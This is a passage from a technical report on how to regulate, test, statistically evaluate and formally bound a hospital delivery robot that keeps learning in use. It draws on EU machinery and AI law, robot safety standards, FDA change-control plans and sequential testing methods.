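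The limit on wrong answers depends on the update rule. With FETA, a limit of 20% would leave almost no margin for moves the robot was already confident about, because FETA gives extra weight to answers that contradict the policy.

Updating once a night also limits the number of versions to 365 a year. At 18 updates per route and 30 deliveries a day, an agent that adapts while travelling would produce 540 versions a day, or almost 200,000 a year. Testing them all would be much harder than saving them, which would take only about 5 gigabytes a year, since the 6,000 parameters in each version take up about 25 kilobytes.

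### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, though some announcements still give the uncorrected date of 14 January. The regulation covers most machines with a drive system and moving parts, which would normally include a delivery robot.

It doesn't forbid machines that learn. Its central rule on learning bars modifications to settings or rules, by the machine or by its operators, "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations", and this applies during the learning phase too. A manufacturer therefore has to consider what all the permitted updates could do, which is close to the condition for every $k$ above. The European Union adds three requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

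- The system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow recording of data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The rule about movement space creates a legal duty similar to the forbidden-rooms requirement. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A separate log of safety software versions "uploaded" after sale must cover five years from each upload. It isn't clear that "uploaded" includes versions the robot makes itself, but a developer can avoid the question by keeping every version.

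Autonomous mobile machines must also work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. A hospital corridor isn't an enclosed zone, so this robot needs the detectors. Where a remote supervisory function is relevant, the machine can't operate unless that function is active, and the supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. Those actions don't include giving yes or no answers that change the policy, so such answers would probably need a separate channel.

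The assessment procedure depends on whether the learning part performs a safety function, meaning it carries out a protective measure against a risk. Annex I, Part A of the Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products, for everything in Part A. For built-in systems, this requirement covers only the learning safety system, not the rest of the machine.

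The hospital robot's person detector falls under Part A if it adapts during use. If only the choice of route adapts, the policy that chooses the route may fall outside Part A. But if the risk assessment relies on that policy to reduce collisions by avoiding crowded corridors, the policy arguably performs a safety function too. A developer who wants to keep it out of Part A should show that the robot is safe even when the policy chooses the worst available corridor.

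A fixed person detector belongs to Part B. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without suitable standards, these products need a notified body too. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list such standards under the new Regulation.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a certification company, describes two readings. The narrower one covers only systems that keep learning in operation, which are a small minority. The broader one, which Intertek finds support for in research and expert interpretations, considers the system's capabilities as well as when it learns. Both cover a robot that adapts during use. The difference matters more for a developer who freezes the person detector to avoid Part A, because a frozen network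 might still count under the broader reading.

*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a guidance sheet on these two entries in Part A. According to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, the Commission plans to publish its full guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026.

A further question is when a change turns an approved robot into something that needs a new assessment. A "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation must meet all of these conditions:

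- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

Adaptation that stays within a written specification is planned, so it doesn't meet the definition of a substantial modification. Unplanned drift may not meet it either, if it makes the robot more dangerous without requiring a new guard. That robot could still break the rules on control systems, so the definition is a poor way to detect bad updates.

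People can make substantial modifications too. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* reports advice from Cyprus's labour inspectorate that anyone who substantially modifies a machine counts as its manufacturer and must repeat the conformity procedure. Before letting its robot learn from visitors as well as porters, a hospital should find out whether the change could count as a substantial modification.

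### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Navigation robots that adapt during use have this kind of feedback loop.

Under Article 3, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

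The specification of the hospital robot's adaptation is an attempt at such a description. It gives the update rule and its limits, but it can't give the parameters the robot will have in March. An assessor could reasonably argue that a developer has determined a change in advance only if the description also limits the change's effect on performance. The 3-point margin on success would help answer that objection.

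These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. In 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended both laws and took effect in July. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply to machines. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers the Commission to make.

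| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The AI Act dates were still current in October 2026, when *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (Report, 2026) covered them.

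The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for changes determined in advance. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification has a similar effect, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to have submitted the planned changes to an assessor.

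EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. It says the aim is to reorganise obligations without eliminating them, though the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* is more critical, arguing that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The concern is fair for data quality and bias. But the Machinery Regulation already has specific rules for learning control systems, and the Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in all regulated products to August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, moving machinery to a different section won't by itself have made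 the wait longer.

Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The Omnibus also allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in machinery if they first adopt rules for such tests. A test of this kind could be a lawful way to observe how the hospital robot adapts before it is approved.

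### Robot safety standards

Standards usually contain the detailed methods that laws leave out. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them. The revision added earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers. The standard doesn't cover service robots in places open to the public, so the hospital robot's developer could use its methods for limiting speed and contact but couldn't rely on it alone.

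ISO 13482 is a closer fit because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and includes wrong autonomous decisions among its hazards. A revision to cover service robots more broadly was in draft in 2025, so developers need to check which edition is in force when the robot is assessed. Neither standard has a ready-made procedure for approving a policy that retrains itself between deliveries.

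ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. It classifies uses of AI by how much the AI influences a safety function. An AI component that makes safety decisions needs the most scrutiny, and one that is reliably separated from the safety function needs the least. For the hospital robot, this favours letting the route policy learn while the person detector and brakes stay fixed. Whether a fixed safety filter can provide that separation is a technical question.

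### Medicine plans for changes, and aviation freezes the model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before they are made. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. Congress gave this procedure a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024.

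The hospital robot isn't a medical device if it only carries supplies, but its developer could use the same three-part structure:

| Part of the plan | FDA's purpose | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Lists the planned changes | The robot may adjust 6,000 parameters to suit this building |
| Modification protocol | Explains how the manufacturer collects data, retrains, tests and releases an update | The robot learns from the day's deliveries, runs stored tests at night and keeps the old version if the new one fails |
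| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Better routes in this hospital, against possible harm in wards the robot rarely visits |

The FDA's guidance distinguishes automatic updates from manual ones, and changes made to all devices from changes that differ between sites. The hospital robot's updates are automatic and differ between sites, which makes them especially hard to check. The robot has to test these updates itself overnight, so someone has to store suitable tasks with known answers on it beforehand.

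Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and excludes learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn.

A frozen model suits the way regulators approve aircraft, because aircraft fly with the same software that was tested, and every aircraft of the type can carry the same version. Investigators can also reproduce the model's behaviour after an accident. But pilots and operators have to wait for the next approved release before the model improves.

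The hospital could do something similar. The robot would collect data but run a fixed policy, and the developer would adapt a copy elsewhere, test it and install it once a month. This would delay improvements by up to a month and leave twelve versions a year to assess. In a building that changes slowly, the delay may matter very little.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test, a calculation or an inspection. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a well-supported safety case and sets no fixed test that every product must pass. It mainly concerns vehicles without a human driver.

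For a frozen robot, the top claim could name one version of the software. The hospital robot's top claim has to cover its future versions: *every policy that the update rule can produce within its written limits is acceptably safe for deliveries on floors 0 to 3 of this hospital, for one year.* The main claims below it could be:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works only within its operating domain | Tests at wet floors, closed wards and during alarms | Conditions that the robot can't detect |
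| The hazard list covers what learning could change | A review with nurses, porters and infection-control staff | An incident of a kind that isn't on the list |
| The speed and room rules hold for every version | Tests of the fixed detector and brakes with deliberately bad policies | A person the detector misses, whatever the policy |
| Every update stays within the specification | Inspection of the code, and attempts to force a forbidden update | A second route by which the software can change parameters |
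| Success stays within 3 points of the frozen policy | Repeated runs over long streams in different orders | A ward that the test tasks leave out |
| Staff can find and undo a harmful change in time | Trials with faults that the test team introduces | A gradual decline that triggers no alarm |

The last column matters because people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so an assessor should try to make each claim fail. To test the speed rule, the assessor could replace the policy with one that always picks the busiest corridor and then have someone lie on the floor, as a patient might after a fall. If the detector has learned to recognise only standing people, the robot fails with every version of its policy, including the frozen one.

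## How do you test an agent that changes while it is being tested?

A team that sends an adapting robot on 100 deliveries in a row has tested one starting policy and one update rule once, not one policy 100 times, because the policy changes during the run. To learn how the robot usually behaves, the team has to repeat the whole run many times, resetting the robot to the released policy each time.

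### Why the stream is the unit

Suppose a robot makes 100 test deliveries, and an update after the twelfth makes it cut corners too closely. The remaining 88 deliveries all run on policies descended from that update, so if the robot clips a trolley on six of them, the six collisions have one cause. If no bad update occurs, 100 deliveries without a collision mostly show that this one sequence of updates went well.

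Episodes in the same building are alike even when updates are off, because they share glass doors, lighting and layout. Roy and colleagues call the usual assumption that data are independent and identically distributed "fundamentally untrue of the physical world".

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this. In *MemVLN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a navigator with a memory of past observations. They used six held-out tasks in one physical scene. The plain model succeeded 17% of the time. Adding memory raised this to 40%, and extra training raised it to 47%. Six runs can't produce a 40% success rate, but 30 runs with 12 successes can, so the team probably ran each task five times. Repeated runs show how consistent the robot is on each task, but the sample still covers only six tasks in one scene.

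The number of buildings a test needs depends on what the developer claims. The hospital robot from the previous section has a written operating domain of one named building, so all its streams can take place there, with different tasks, people and faults. A developer who wants to sell the robot to any hospital needs to test it in a sample of hospitals, and 200 streams in one hospital would not be a substitute.

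### Designing the streams

A stream should last as long as the robot will work between resets. The hospital robot makes 30 deliveries a day, updates once a night and resets after 30 updates, so a full stream has about 900 deliveries. Existing benchmarks are shorter. *Iterative Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Krantz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) arranges R2R episodes into about 400 tours of 80 buildings, in which the agent keeps its memory for up to 100 episodes. A developer could start with these tours but would have to build longer ones for this robot.

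Next, the team runs the frozen policy on the same tasks, from the same starting points. Without this control, the team could mistake an easy week for successful learning. A third run, with adaptation on but a reset before every episode, separates what the robot learns within an episode from what it carries over. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) includes this comparison for a method that re-ranks the available moves. On REVERIE's test split, the HAMT model succeeded in 30.40% of episodes when frozen, 32.62% when reset before each episode, and 34.73% when it kept its changes between episodes. About half of the gain came from learning within the episode, and a developer could keep that half while resetting the robot before every delivery.

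The team then repeats the stream with the tasks in different orders. *AirAnchor* (2026) did this for a simulated drone that follows instructions and remembers landmarks. The drone's success rate hardly changed across three random orders, but its navigation error varied more, because the order determined which landmarks it already knew when it set out. Three orders are too few to find the bad ones, since a fourth random order has a one in four chance of being worse than all of them. After 19 random orders, the chance that the next is worse than all the others falls to one in 20. Some orders should also imitate real work, with long runs of similar deliveries.

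Some streams should return to places the robot has left. The repeated passes that Hoang and colleagues used on image classifiers were a test of this kind. For the hospital robot, the team could use two weeks on floor 1, two weeks on floor 2, and then tests on both floors with updates off. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version tested | Success on floor 1 (%) | Success on floor 2 (%) |
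|---|---|---|
| Released policy | 80 | 81 |
| After two weeks on floor 1 | 84 | 78 |
| After two more weeks on floor 2 | 80 | 85 |

Learning floor 1 lowered the robot's performance on floor 2 by three points, which is negative transfer. Learning floor 2 then erased the whole gain on floor 1, which is forgetting. A single average over the month would show neither loss.

Testing a robot's memory requires tasks it can complete only by using that memory. *Mem-X* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has 710 sessions in 34 simulated buildings, with later instructions that refer to objects or routes from earlier episodes. In the hardest sessions, the robot starts somewhere it has never seen and must find its way back to a familiar area, then follow part of an earlier route. The benchmark counts a success only if the robot visits the remembered places in the right order before it reaches the goal. Sessions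 average about three episodes, so they test whether an agent can use its memory at all but provide little evidence about its condition after a month.

In the same paper, Shi and colleagues report a failure that no test of single episodes could reveal. An older navigator called CMA keeps an internal state that summarises what it has observed and normally starts empty in each episode. When they carried that state over to the next episode, CMA stopped immediately.

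### Saved versions and a fixed set of safety tasks

The team should save the policy after every update and later run the saved copies, with updates off, on a fixed set of safety tasks. For the hospital robot, the set could include a child behind a corner, a patient lying on the floor, an instruction to enter an operating theatre, and a destination that looks much like the room next to it. Because every version faces the same tasks, if one fails a task that earlier versions passed, the cause is probably a change in the policy, and the team can use the saved copies to find which night it happened.

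With updates off, each copy is an ordinary frozen policy, so the team can use standard statistics on it, but the results apply only to that copy. To draw conclusions about the update rule, the team has to compare copies across many streams.

The robot must not learn from the safety tasks, or it may get good at those particular tasks. The team therefore has to switch off updates and keep records of the tasks out of the robot's memory and feedback store. A method such as FSTTA, which changes the policy every three steps, also needs a second run with updates on, because the first run would miss problems that updates cause partway through a route. The team discards the changed policy after the second run.

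Testing all 30 versions in each of the 179 streams on 200 safety tasks would require more than a million simulated episodes. Testing four versions per stream, including the last, reduces this to 143,200.

### Deliberate stress

*RobustNav*, by Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, provides a useful list of faults for navigation robots. Seven affect the camera, including dirt on the lens, blur, poor light and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees. Four affect movement. In one, each 0.25 m forward step veers by 10 degrees, putting the robot up to 0.043 m off its line. Over 10 m, this adds up to as much as 1.7 m unless the policy corrects it. Under such faults, the agents collided more and often failed to end the episode.

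The framework gives an agent about 166,000 steps in the altered building to adapt without labels before its test. Episodes last at most 300 steps, so this is at least 553 episodes. The step limit is based on how long an agent with full supervision needed to recover. A hospital robot would be making deliveries during those episodes, so the team should also measure its performance while it is recovering.

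The team should introduce each fault partway through a stream and then remove it, to check whether the robot recovers. An adapting robot that has spent three days learning from blurred images may still perform badly after someone cleans its lens, whereas a robot that doesn't adapt would recover immediately.

| Stress | How the team introduces it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A dirty lens from delivery 300 to 390 | Whether success returns to its earlier level after cleaning |
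| Wrong feedback | 10% random errors, then the same number of errors all about one door | Whether behaviour near that door changes |
| No feedback | Nobody answers for a week | Whether the robot really makes no updates |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Take this to the ward" when the robot serves two | Whether it asks, and whether it learns from a guess |
| Sudden change | A corridor closes overnight, then reopens | Safety on the first day, and success after the reopening |

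The 10% in the second row is the limit in the hospital robot's specification. A test at 20% would show how much margin remains if porters are less accurate than the developer assumed.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the faults reserved for testing. An assessor can apply the same rule by keeping a few faults secret from the developer, since a robot that copes with the listed faults may still do badly with others.

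### Searching for failures automatically

A list of stresses contains only the ones people thought of. An automated search tries many more situations in simulation and uses each result to choose the next. The search needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes one such score, the satisfaction margin, which is positive when a run meets a formal requirement and negative when the run breaks it.

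For the hospital robot's speed rule, the margin while a person stays close is $0.3 - v$, where $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second. If the robot passes a visitor at 0.25 m/s, the margin is 0.05. The search moves the visitor's starting point, and the margin falls to 0.02. It then dims the lights, and the robot passes at 0.34 m/s, giving a margin of −0.04, which is a violation. The robot meets the rule in both of the first two situations, so a plain pass or fail would not have guided the search toward the second.

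If the robot adapts, the search for failures must also vary the robot's history, meaning the order of the tasks, the feedback and the changes to the building. Each attempt then requires running a whole stream. Starting from saved versions of the robot takes much less work, but it can only find failures close to histories the team has already tried.

The share of failures in a search isn't an estimate of how often the robot will fail, because the search looks for trouble. Suppose people step out of doorways on 1% of real deliveries, but the search puts them in half of its 1,000 runs. The robot hits 40 of them and nobody else. The raw failure rate is 4%. Importance sampling corrects it by weighting each run by how common its situation is in real use:

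$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in real use and $q(x)$ is how often the search chose it. Each of the 40 failures has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $40 \times 0.02/1000 = 0.0008$, or one collision in 1,250 deliveries.

This works only if the team knows both frequencies and the search gives every situation that could cause a failure some chance of being chosen. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-driving research has used importance sampling to estimate safety, but that the real mix of situations is hard to model, which can bias the guarantees. For an adapting robot, $p$ would have to describe whole months of work, including how porters answer when they are tired,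 and few developers could describe that credibly. A search is therefore better at finding failures for the developer to fix than at estimating how many remain, and failures may exist even if it finds none.

A simulator can also hide failures. Some teams now use video models that generate what the robot's camera would show after each action. Wan and colleagues warn that a generated run can end in success when the real robot would have failed. A failure in simulation at least gives the team a specific case to try on the real robot.

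### How many streams are enough?

Suppose the requirement is at most one collision in 1,000 episodes. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent episodes would be $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, the team needs enough episodes to push this chance down to 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

So 2,995 independent episodes without a collision would be enough. If the team wants to allow for one collision, it needs about 4,740 episodes, and it has to choose between the two plans before the test begins.

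Episodes in a stream aren't independent. The within-stream correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two episodes from one stream are than two from different streams. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all episodes in a stream turn out the same. For streams of $m$ episodes, survey statisticians multiply the sample size by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$$

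With streams of 100 episodes and a correlation of 0.05, the team needs $2995 \times 5.95 \approx 17{,}800$ episodes, or 179 streams. One robot making 30 deliveries a day would take about 20 months, so most of this test has to happen in simulation.

| Correlation within a stream | Streams of 100 episodes | Streams of 900 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 179 | 153 |
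| 0.2 | 623 | 602 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |

At a correlation of 0.05, making the streams nine times longer reduces the number needed by only 26. The team still needs long streams to find problems that develop slowly, but long streams can't replace a large number of separate ones.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The team records every collision.
- The streams are independent of one another, and each starts from the released policy.
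- Tasks, people and faults occur as often as they will in real use.
- The robot's software, including the update rule, stays the same throughout.
- The correlation really is 0.05.

The last assumption is the weakest. A test with no collisions gives no information about how collisions cluster. A team could measure the correlation of near misses, such as passing within 0.5 m of a person, but would have to assume that collisions cluster similarly. Episodes far apart in a long stream may also be less alike than neighbouring ones, so a correlation measured on short streams could be too high for long ones.

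The design effect is an approximation developed for averages, not for tests with no failures. It seems cautious here. Suppose 2% of streams go bad and have collisions in about 5% of their episodes, while the rest have none. The overall rate and the correlation are unchanged, but an exact calculation requires 152 clean streams instead of 179.

The result is also an average over the stream. A robot that had no collisions in its first 800 deliveries and then one in every 111 would average one in 1,000 over 900 deliveries, yet be dangerous by the end of the month. The team should also count collisions by week, and choose the stream length so that its last week resembles the last week of real use.

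A simpler claim doesn't need the correlation. If each stream counts as a single pass or fail, 59 streams in a row without a collision show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 streams contain a collision. This is weaker than a claim of one collision per 1,000 deliveries, but easier to defend.

The same arithmetic applies to episodes that share a building. RobustNav tests agents on about 1,100 episodes in 15 simulated apartments. If the correlation between episodes in the same apartment were 0.05, those episodes would give about as much information as 240 independent ones.

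### Comparing each task with the frozen policy

If the frozen and adapted policies attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that adaptation fixed, $c$ the number it broke, and $n$ the total. The change in success rate, $(b-c)/n$, has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, on 500 stored deliveries, a saved version turns 25 failures into successes and 30 successes into failures. The success rate falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The true loss could plausibly be as large as 3.4 points (the one-sided 95% limit), so the team hasn't shown that the robot meets its requirement of losing at most 3 points. If the two policies had attempted different deliveries, the limit would have been about 5 points.

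Pairing also saves trials. If adaptation leaves the true success rate unchanged but alters the outcome of 11% of tasks, the team needs about 760 paired tasks for an 80% chance of showing that any loss in success rate is below 3 percentage points. Without pairing, it would need about 2,030 tasks for each policy. These figures are for testing one saved version. To test the update rule, the team calculates the difference in success rate for each stream and checks how much it varies between streams.

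The 30 broken tasks should be listed in a separate table, because staff rely on deliveries that the robot has always completed. Better deliveries to the laundry do little to make up for losing night deliveries to intensive care.

Some tasks will change outcome by chance. If the team runs the frozen policy twice and 20 of the 500 outcomes differ, about 10 of the 30 broken tasks may have failed by chance. Rerunning each broken task several times with both policies helps identify the real failures. For safety tasks, a single confirmed new failure should stop the release, however many other tasks adaptation has fixed.

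### New statistical methods for robot trials

Real trials are slow, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The usual significance tests don't allow this. If a team checks a test at the 5% level five times at equal intervals and stops at the first positive result, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. It calculates in advance which combinations of successes and failures justify stopping, while holding the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each to find the difference. But in a task with a toy carrot and a plate, where the gap was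 8 or 9 percentage points, 100 trials of each policy weren't enough to tell which was better. Many of the reported gains from adaptation are no larger than this gap.

A later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a running total of evidence, $X$, that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right)$$

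Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the evaluator must set before seeing the next result. The test ends when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. With $\xi = 0.5$, $X$ grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. It passes 20 after eight wins with no losses, or after ten wins with one loss.

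If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and a theorem of probability guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is why checking the results early does no harm. In a comparison of robot arms on five household tasks, a fixed plan called for 500 physical trials, while STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE with partial credit needed 286. In simulation, the numbers were 2,000, 1,280 and 598.

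The paper warns that such methods "rely crucially on i.i.d. evaluation data", and consecutive episodes of an adapting robot are not i.i.d. But N-SCORE accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a team could treat each pair of streams as one trial and score each stream by its success rate. This would be valid but slow. If adaptation raised the success rate by exactly 4 percentage points in every stream, $X$ could grow by at most 4% per pair, and the test would take 77 pairs. The team could instead count each pair as a win for the agent with more successes. That might take only eight pairs, but a win by one success would count as much as a win by a hundred.

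A developer often has several candidates, such as the frozen policy, two update rules, and each rule with weekly resets. Ranking these five takes ten comparisons. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among them raises the threshold for $X$ from 20 to 200, which takes fourteen straight wins to reach instead of eight. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials by choosing which policy to try next and by reassigning each settled comparison's share of the error rate to those still open. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. It can also use simulation results to decide where to start. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking takes longer, but the limit on errors still holds.

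SureSim, the method in the 2025 paper on imperfect simulators, uses simulation to estimate how well a single policy performs. The team runs some real trials, repeats each one in simulation, and runs many more in simulation only:

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulation}}$$

$Y_i$ is the result of real trial $i$, $f_i$ is the result of its simulated copy, and the $f_j$ are the results of the extra simulations. If 60 real deliveries succeed 70% of the time, their copies 80%, and 700 further simulated deliveries 82%, the estimate is $82 - 10 = 72\%$. (This is the simplest form. The version that worked best also includes the paired simulations in the second average.)

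Badithela and colleagues tested whether simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a robot arm that picked up about 120 kinds of object. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired trials narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the real trials. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 in that test. With another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the correlation was about zero, simulation saved no real trials. Even 50,000 simulations couldn't narrow the interval beyond a limit that depends on how much the paired real and simulated results differ.

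In these experiments, simulation replaced only about a quarter of the real trials. A navigation team would also need a simulated copy of the actual building. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title but about robot arms, makes such copies from images using 3D Gaussian splatting. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, extend the idea of replacing some real trials with simulated ones so that evaluators can check the interval after every trial.

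Choosing the real trials well also helps. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose 100 trials for a robot arm when the camera angle, table height and object position can all vary. Its method uses earlier results to pick the next combination to test. For a delivery robot, the factors might be crowding, light and the policy's age.

These methods, used mostly on robot arms, evaluate a fixed policy, such as version 17. To learn how good the next version will be, a team has to apply them to whole streams, which nobody seems to have done yet for a navigation robot.

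### Releasing the robot in stages

The tests above mix simulation with real trials, and it is safest to move from one to the other gradually. The criteria for the hospital robot could be:

| Stage | What controls the robot | What the team must show before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The adapting policy | 179 streams without a collision, recovery from every stress, and no confirmed new failure on a safety task |
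| Closed site | The adapting policy, with actors and dummies | Real braking and detection match the simulation, and a reset restores the released version exactly |
| Adaptation computed but not acted on | The frozen policy, while a copy adapts | The copy stays within its specification for 30 nights and passes the safety tasks each morning |
| Supervised pilot | The adapting policy, with an attendant who can stop it | No collision in full streams, and an explanation for every time the attendant stepped in |

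At the closed site, the team can stage encounters that would be too risky with patients, such as a dummy that rolls out from behind a door. It can also install the worst versions from the simulated streams and check that braking and detection still work with them. The team should also reproduce every trial in simulation. If the real and simulated results rarely agree, the 179 clean streams are weak evidence about the real robot, and the team needs a better simulator before it continues.

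The third stage takes place in the real hospital but exposes nobody to an adapted policy. The robot follows the frozen policy while a second copy of the software learns from the same images and answers without controlling the robot. The team records how often the copy would have chosen a different move. This shows how real porters and corridors affect the updates, which the simulator could only approximate.

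While the frozen policy controls the robot, the test can't show where the adapting copy's choices would lead. If the copy would have turned left and the robot turns right, the copy doesn't see what was on the left, and its next update uses images from the right. The porters' answers are also about the frozen policy's moves. The main worry with adaptation is that errors will compound, and this can't happen fully until the adapted policy controls the robot.

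A month of the supervised pilot with one robot gives 900 deliveries but only one stream. Even if the deliveries were independent, 900 without a collision would only show a rate below about 1 in 300, so the pilot can't confirm the limit of 1 in 1,000. It can, however, reveal that the simulation left something out. The best evidence of this is the attendant's interventions. The team should count each one as a failure unless a replay shows that the robot would have stopped by itself, because otherwise an alert attendant could make a dangerous robot look safe.

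If the developer changes the update rule after the pilot, even to fix a fault the pilot revealed, the robot goes back to simulation, because the earlier streams tested a different rule.

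## Can a property be proved for every version that adaptation could produce?

Tests can only sample the versions that an adapting robot might run, but a proof can cover all of them if the developer can describe in advance the set they must stay in. This set is usually a region of parameters around the released policy. The developer proves once that every policy in the region has the required property, and the robot's software then keeps each update inside it. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot learned its parameters, so it still holds if the robot learns from a misleading poster or from wrong answers.

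### One decision with linear scores

Suppose a policy scores each action by taking the dot product of a weight vector $w_a$ and a vector $x$ that describes what the robot observes, then chooses the action with the highest score. At one doorway, the safe action is to turn back, and it scores 0.6 higher than the unsafe action. The vector $x$ has length 2.

If adaptation moves each weight vector by a distance of at most $r$, each score changes by at most $2r$. In the worst case the safe score falls by $2r$ while the unsafe one rises by $2r$, so the safe action stays ahead as long as

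$$0.6 - 4r > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r < 0.15$$

If each update moves a weight vector by at most 0.001, then $k$ updates move it by at most $0.001k$, whatever their directions. The guarantee therefore covers 149 updates, and the 150th could produce a tie. The hospital robot resets after 30 updates, when the safe action would still lead by at least 0.48.

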